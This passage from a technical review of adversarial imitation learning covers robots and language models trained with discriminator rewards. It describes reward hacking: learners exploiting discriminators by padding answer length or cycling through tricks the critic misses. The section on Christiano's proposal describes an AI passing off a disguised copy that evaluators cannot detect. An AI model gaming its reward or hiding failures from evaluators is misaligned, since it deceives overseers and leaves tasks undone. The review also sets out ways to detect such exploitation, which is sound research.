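| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

The early-frame term made little difference to plain lifting, but with extra blocks present it raised the score sixfold when combined with augmentation, and only then. Spectral normalisation, the best general regulariser in Orsini and colleagues' study, improved GAIL slightly but still failed with the extra blocks. Żołna and colleagues explain that the discriminator has to locate the red block to reward lifting, so a general restriction cannot stop it from locating the other blocks.

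"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" reports how well a learner does with a useless discriminator, which gives every expert frame a reward of 1 and every learner frame a reward of 0. On plain lifting, the learner still reached about half of TRAIL's score, probably because its replay buffer included the demonstrations. With extra blocks, it made no progress. A moderate score on an easy task is therefore poor evidence that the discriminator's reward is informative.

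TRAIL still depends on the designer's knowledge of the task. Early frames don't show cues that appear only later, such as a shadow that falls at the end of each demonstration. If the starting position matters to the task, the method may also remove information on which the reward should depend.

### Learner successes with the wrong label

Early stopping keeps successes out of the learner's data. Xu and Denil instead correct the discriminator's loss to account for these successes. They use positive-unlabelled learning, the idea behind the PUGAIL regulariser, where η is the share of successes in the learner's data and the rest are failures.

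Let L₁ be the average loss for labelling examples as successes, −log D, and L₀ the average loss for labelling them as failures, −log(1 − D). The loss on the learner's failures is unknown, because nobody has marked which episodes failed. But the learner's data are a mixture, and if its successes resemble the expert's, then

(1 − η) × L₀(failures) = L₀(learner) − η × L₀(expert)

Everything on the right is measurable. The discriminator therefore minimises

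η × L₁(expert) + max(−β, L₀(learner) − η × L₀(expert))

The true loss on failures cannot be negative, but a network that memorises the demonstrations can push the estimate below zero. The maximum limits this, with β as a small tolerance.

For example, suppose the learner succeeds in half its episodes and all successes look alike. An ordinary discriminator's optimal output for a success is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. With η = 0.5, the corrected loss raises this to 1 because it no longer penalizes high outputs on the learner's successes. The optimal output for failures is 0 in both cases.

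Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated walker and on robot arms that had to lift or stack objects. Every method came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, GAIL without augmentation overfitted from the start, while the corrected method learned faster than augmented GAIL and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, the corrected method did much better than GAIL but fell short of the best possible performance. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations, while the corrected discriminator still accepted all of them. Both rejected recorded failures.

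The discriminator rejected nearly everything when η was too low and accepted nearly everything, including failures, when it was too high. Raising η to avoid rejecting correct behaviour can therefore make exploitation easier. The right value also rises as the learner improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and left this problem to later work.

They also used the method to protect their supervised reward models from exploitation. A second classifier learned which states resembled the labelled data, and the policy received the predicted reward only in those states. In the lifting task, the policy stopped receiving reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view.

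### When the discriminator cannot tell

AI safety researchers raised the same problem for systems much more capable than a robot arm. An imitator trained against a discriminator is only as faithful as the discriminator's ability to notice differences. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out a version of imitation that depends on this ability in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human and an AI system both perform a task, and an evaluator guesses which of them produced each result. The argument that the AI system will learn the task has four steps:

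1. The human always completes the task.
2. The evaluator can learn to distinguish success from failure.
3. If the AI system fails, the evaluator can therefore distinguish it from the human.
4. If the evaluator cannot distinguish them, the AI system must be succeeding.

The second step is the weak point. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the AI system copies an obscure one with a few changes. The system needs only that one picture, but an evaluator would have to know every picture the system might have copied. Even an evaluator with better judgement overall can miss the copying, and the system then earns the same reward as it would for original work.

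One possible fix is to show the evaluator how the system produced its result, including which pictures it consulted. That can work when the evaluator grades results directly. In adversarial imitation, however, a record of the system's internal workings also reveals that the result didn't come from the human, so the discriminator could reject every result, good or bad, just as it could by looking at the colour of the floor.

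Christiano proposes that the human complete the task in a way that looks as much as possible like the AI system's work. This helps when the system cannot copy the human's usual method, but it succeeds only if both can do the task in ways the evaluator cannot tell apart. For example, a human who can only walk and a system that can only crawl have no such method. The proposal doesn't help the evaluator recognise a disguised failure, since it still assumes the second step.

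Under the proposal, the AI system optimises only the evaluator's guesses, not the consequences of its actions in the world, so it has less reason to engineer a catastrophe. It also has an incentive to avoid catastrophic consequences, but only those the evaluator can recognise as unlike anything the human would cause. Training may still produce a system that mostly behaves as intended but deviates in unexpected ways.

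### How to detect exploitation

Neither a high reward nor chance-level discriminator accuracy shows whether the policy is exploiting the discriminator. Chance-level accuracy may mean that the learner matches the expert or that the discriminator is too weak to tell them apart. If the best possible discriminator has accuracy p on an equal mixture of expert and learner steps, then for any reward between 0 and 1, the expert's and learner's average rewards per step differ by at most 2p − 1. For example, an accuracy of 52% would guarantee a difference of at most 0.04. A trained discriminator's accuracy gives no such guarantee, because a better discriminator might easily separate the two.

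In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL to play Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The discriminator's accuracy was 55–60% and its loss was 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from random guessing. Yet the learner played badly, drifting passively towards the centre of the board.

The discriminator seems to have missed an obvious difference between the learner and the expert. The learner's movement commands were at their limit of 1 metre per second in 99.65% of steps, while the expert's never exceeded 0.2. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have separated the two by action size alone, but that fits badly with its low accuracy, since such a rule would be right more than 99% of the time. The discriminator may have missed the difference because the researchers paused its training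 whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples exceeded 75%.

They also probed the discriminator by changing one feature at a time. As the peg moved away from the ball with everything else fixed, the logit fell steadily from 0.09 to 0. The discriminator had correctly associated staying near the ball with the expert, but its output D fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. Such a sweep shows what the reward responds to, but not whether that response caused the learner's behaviour.

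Researchers can run a stronger check by training a new discriminator on the finished learner's behaviour and on demonstrations that the original never used, then measuring its accuracy on further held-out data. If the new discriminator has the same inputs as the original, it can reveal errors that the original missed because its training was poor or interrupted. To detect the parked robot, it would also need the robot's speed as an input. High accuracy doesn't prove that the learner has failed, however, because the new discriminator may be relying on an irrelevant difference, such as the colour of the floor.

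Held-out demonstrations can expose irrelevant cues as well as overfitting, and high scores for recorded failures show that the reward can be exploited. But a collection of known failures may not include the one that the current policy produces, so researchers also need to measure that policy's performance on the task. The evaluation of AMP, for example, measured how far the character's joints were from their positions in the recorded motion, after correcting for differences in timing. These measurements have to continue throughout training. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) reports that GAIL's performance dropped suddenly after long training on two simple control tasks, and points out that users without access to the true reward would not know it had dropped.

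Human inspection can catch failures that nobody thought to measure, such as a character lying still when it should be rolling, but the inspector needs more information than the discriminator has. In Xu and Denil's lifting task, a person watching through the reward model's camera might also have missed the dropped object. A second camera with a view of the gripper would have shown it.

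## Discriminator rewards for language models

Adversarial imitation can also train a language model to write like a person or a stronger model. The training loop stays the same, but the states, actions and dynamics differ from a robot's in ways that affect which problems matter.

### Text as states and actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible token. The demonstrations are answers written by people or by a stronger model, called the teacher. Developers usually train on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. SFT is a form of behavioural cloning and has the same risk of compounding error. *SODA* (2026) describes it as the standard method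 when a developer has only a teacher's text.

Many adversarial methods treat the whole answer as one action. The discriminator takes the prompt and the finished answer and gives a single reward. Every episode therefore has one step, so the sign of the reward can't encourage longer or shorter episodes, although the discriminator may still give long answers higher rewards. Most of the methods below train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt therefore doesn't change the policy update.

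The dynamics are known and never change, since choosing a token always appends it to the text. Disentangling the reward therefore matters less here than for robots. AIRL's recovery theorem would not apply to single tokens anyway, because two texts are linked only if they are identical except for their last token. When a developer reuses a reward for text, the prompts and the model writing the answers change. Either change can produce text unlike anything the discriminator trained on.

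### A reward built from eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, give their discriminator only eight numbers about each answer:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model assigns on a scale from 1 to 10 and the method divides by 10
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model computes from the words in the answer
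- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

Their method, PARED, adds the square of each feature and the product of each pair, which makes 44 inputs z₁ to z₄₄. A logistic regression combines them:

D = sigmoid(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₄₄z₄₄)

The reward is log D. For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. One policy served both audiences, but each audience had its own discriminator, so a feature could count differently for each. After a short warm-up, the program refitted the discriminators on every new batch of the learner's answers. Each fit gave half the weight to recent answers and their matching demonstrations, and half to the initial data.

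The reward can favour longer answers even when their content is no better. In a version fitted once to answers from a model that had already gone through SFT, the adult discriminator had coefficients of 2.57 for length, 2.75 for length squared, −1.78 for length times helpfulness, and 2.68 for length times harmlessness. Leaving topics aside, if an answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, stretching it from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.8 to the logit, enough to raise D from 0.50 to 0.94.

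Wiliński and colleagues compared PARED with two alternatives. "Direct reward" maximises the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores without a discriminator. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The table gives each model's win rate against its original version, excluding ties, as judged by another language model. UltraFeedback is a second set of prompts, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2.

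| Training | Qwen, main prompts | Gemma 3 4B, main prompts | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| PARED after SFT | 85.8% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% | – |
| Direct reward after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% | – |

PARED improved on SFT by 7 to 12 points. With 500 demonstrations, it raised Qwen's win rate on the main prompts from 57.9% to 65.5%. But the direct reward did much better than PARED on Gemma, so learning the feature weights from demonstrations was not always worthwhile. Two of the features are quality judgements by another model, so PARED's reward doesn't come from the demonstrations alone.

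The gains after SFT also did not come with closer imitation. During PARED training, the distance between the learner's features and those of the demonstrations roughly tripled on Qwen's main prompts and grew in the other two settings.

### How this differs from preference pairs

Developers usually collect preference pairs by asking people or models which of two answers is better. PARED doesn't need these comparisons because it is already clear which answers came from the expert. The DPO baseline used the same information, treating the expert's answer as preferred and a saved answer from Qwen as rejected, even when Gemma was the learner.

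DPO has no separate reward model. It scores an answer as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the learner's probability of the answer, π_ref is the starting model's probability and β is a constant. Training changes the learner's probabilities directly to widen the gap between the scores of the two answers. If the score could be any function of the text, training on such pairs would rank answers by the density ratio, as an ideal discriminator does. DPO uses the full text, but its rejected answers stay the same throughout training. PARED compares the demonstrations with the learner's current answers, but only through the chosen features, so the learner cannot learn anything that those features don't capture.

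The paper's appendices describe that limit. The best logistic discriminator outputs one half everywhere once the learner's averages of the 44 inputs equal the demonstrations' averages. The reward is then constant, even if the two sets of answers differ in accuracy or in any other way the inputs don't capture. The appendices also note that Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for log D concerns a generator that receives the discriminator's gradient, so it doesn't show that log D gives a stronger signal when the learner receives only a numerical reward.

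A control experiment suggests that the discriminator partly detects which model wrote an answer. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random demonstration above a random answer from the other source, was about 0.87 when a different model wrote the other answers, but 0.68 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets and only its instructions differed. Despite the paper's title, language models wrote the demonstrations in all the experiments. The reported uncertainty doesn't cover differences between training runs.

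### Fixed and updated discriminators

The length coefficients became a weakness when Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator. Starting from the SFT model, average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, AUC had fallen to 0.08, so the discriminator nearly always scored the learner's answers above the expert's. In a matching run with updates, length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens and AUC stayed near one half. The win rates were 58.1% with the fixed discriminator and 85.8% with the updated one.

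Without length among the features, the fixed version won 83.7% and the updated one 84.6%. Most of the benefit of updating therefore came from stopping one exploit. Wiliński and colleagues cite a similar problem in Damani and colleagues' VARL method, where discriminators given whole stories exploited length and made training unstable, while those given summarised features were steadier.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found the same kind of failure with a discriminator that reads the full text. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a smaller "student" model on GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an added output that gives one score S to a prompt and its complete answer. For each prompt, its loss is

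−log sigmoid(S(teacher's answer) − S(student's answer))

and the student's reward is S for its own answer. Both models train on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. The discriminator then updates at every step for two more passes. This warm-up matters. When the discriminator skipped it, a student with 7 billion parameters ended up slightly below SFT on the main test.

For the fixed version, the researchers trained the discriminator for two passes against an unchanging SFT student, then froze it and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With an updated discriminator, training stayed stable for the full run of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

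However, updating didn't keep the student's answers at the teacher's length. The next table shows results on held-out prompts from the training source. GPT-4o rated each model's answer and a reference answer, and the score is the model's percentage of the combined rating, so 50 means the two were rated equally. The teacher scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Score, SFT | Score, GAD | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, GAD |
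|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat SFT by 0.5 to 1.6 points, but its students wrote 13% to 33% more than the teacher, while SFT students closely matched the teacher's length. Ye and colleagues attribute this to GAD preserving the student's original length. That roughly fits their other three test sets, but on this test set all five students wrote more than they had before training. The researchers also chose each final model by its GPT-4o score among those of acceptable length. If the judge prefers longer answers, length may account for part of the gain, but probably not all of it, since human raters also preferred GAD's answers to SFT's in most comparisons.

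### Keeping old answers in the discriminator's data

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) fills half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the last 16 steps to keep GAD's discriminator from forgetting the student's earlier mistakes. The student still learns only from newly generated answers.

They prove that the score from GAD's optimal discriminator is the log of the density ratio between the teacher's answers and the student answers used as negative examples, plus a constant for each prompt. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse. When all the negatives are fresh samples from the student, A scores 2.77 higher than B. If half the negatives instead come from a store where A and B are equally common, the gap shrinks to 2.01.

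Ma and colleagues value the smaller gap because it makes the reward depend less on one version of the student. In this example, though, it wouldn't change the student's update, because their version of GRPO divides rewards by the spread within the group, which cancels out the size of the gap when there are only two kinds of answer. Storing old answers changes the update only if it alters the order or relative spacing of the scores. It also introduces the same bias as DAC's replay buffer. The gap should be zero once the student matches the teacher, but with the same stored answers it would still be 0.77 in favour of A until newer answers replaced them.

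The stored answers helped in practice. Across two students and three judge models, average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD's and 1.4 to 3.8 points higher than SFT's. GAD beat SFT by 0.1 to 2.4 points in these reruns, depending on the judge and the student. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once instead of six times.

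### Learning to reason from demonstrations

Developers usually train a model to reason by letting it write out intermediate steps and rewarding it when a program, the verifier, confirms the final answer. Many tasks have no verifier. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, replace it with an adversarial critic in a method called RARO. They start from a relative of the maximum entropy model, in which the best policy for a reward r is

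π(a|q) = π_ref(a|q) × exp(r(a,q)/β) / Z(q)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, π_ref is the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to one. As in maximum entropy IRL, training raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers.

In RARO, one language model acts as both learner and critic. As critic, it is given the question, the expert's answer and the learner's answer, but not the learner's reasoning. It reasons about the two answers, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie unless its chance of being right is above 55%. The learner gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Ties give the learner a steady reward when the answers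 are equally good, whereas forced guesses would make its reward random. The critic isn't rewarded for calibrated probabilities, so its verdicts don't estimate the density ratio.

Both roles train at every step, and half of the critic's comparisons come from a buffer of all past answers. The table gives accuracy for the mathematical tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over a human poet's.

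| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath problems, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The DeepMath result relies on unusually informative demonstrations, because each one is the problem's correct final answer. If the learner's answer matches it, the critic can label the pair a tie without solving the problem, which is close to what a verifier does. Poems can't be checked this way, so the improvement on poetry is better evidence that a critic can learn from demonstrations alone. But training on poetry was less stable, and rewards rose and fell repeatedly.

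When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the learner cycled through a set of tricks as the critic repeatedly lost the ability to detect them. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and it eventually labeled every comparison a tie. Accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, slightly below SFT. During normal training on DeepMath, responses grew longer, but the critic's input didn't include the reasoning, so it couldn't have rewarded longer reasoning directly.

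The method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, R-AIRL, does show the discriminator the reasoning. A classifier reads the prompt and the text up to each token and outputs a probability D for that token. To stop it from learning the expert's style, the method doesn't label text by who wrote it:

- Positive examples are the expert's solutions and any learner's solution that reaches the same final answer.
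- Negative examples are the learner's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted.

The reward is the average logit over the tokens, so length alone does not increase it. Despite the method's name, its discriminator contains neither the policy's probability nor a shaping term, the two parts that distinguish AIRL from GAIL. The more important change is to the labels, which now separate solutions that agree with the expert's answer from those that don't, so the reward need not become flat as the learner improves. For a mathematics problem with a correct demonstration, however, a verifier would make the same check.

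In R-AIRL, the discriminator trains alone for 250 steps and then alternates with the policy. R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions in each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy when the discriminator scored only the last token, compared with 70.1% for SFT. Accuracy was 38.4% when the discriminator scored every token. In some runs, most often those with rewards for every token, the learned reward rose but accuracy did not. The researchers think that scoring every token multiplies the effect of the discriminator's errors.

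### Using the reward to rank answers

A discriminator can remain useful after training if it can pick the best of several answers. This differs from its training task because all the candidates now come from the same model.

PARED's reward was only modestly effective at selecting among candidates. The one it selected from 16 beat a random one in 58.2% of comparisons, even though the discriminators separated expert from learner with AUCs of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the candidates were too similar for selection to help much.

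RARO's critic compares answers in a knockout tournament, voting four times on each pair. With 16 candidates, the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, and the 1.5B model's success rate at making 24 rose from 54.4% to 75.0%. The 7B model's win rate on poetry stayed at 25.0%. The critic was thus most useful for ranking when it could check an answer by calculation.

Using R-AIRL's reward to choose the best of 16 sampled responses improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the GSM8K model that had trained poorly with per-token rewards. That model still scored well below SFT. The best Qwen2.5-7B model on GSM8K gained 3 points, reaching 88.8%.

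The researchers also tested R-AIRL's rewards on new policies and new prompts. They used rewards learned with Llama and Qwen3 models to rank solutions by an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B, often on a different dataset from the one used to learn the reward. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. With many candidates, choosing the most common final answer worked better than using the reward alone, and counting each solution as a vote for its answer, weighted by its reward, worked best.
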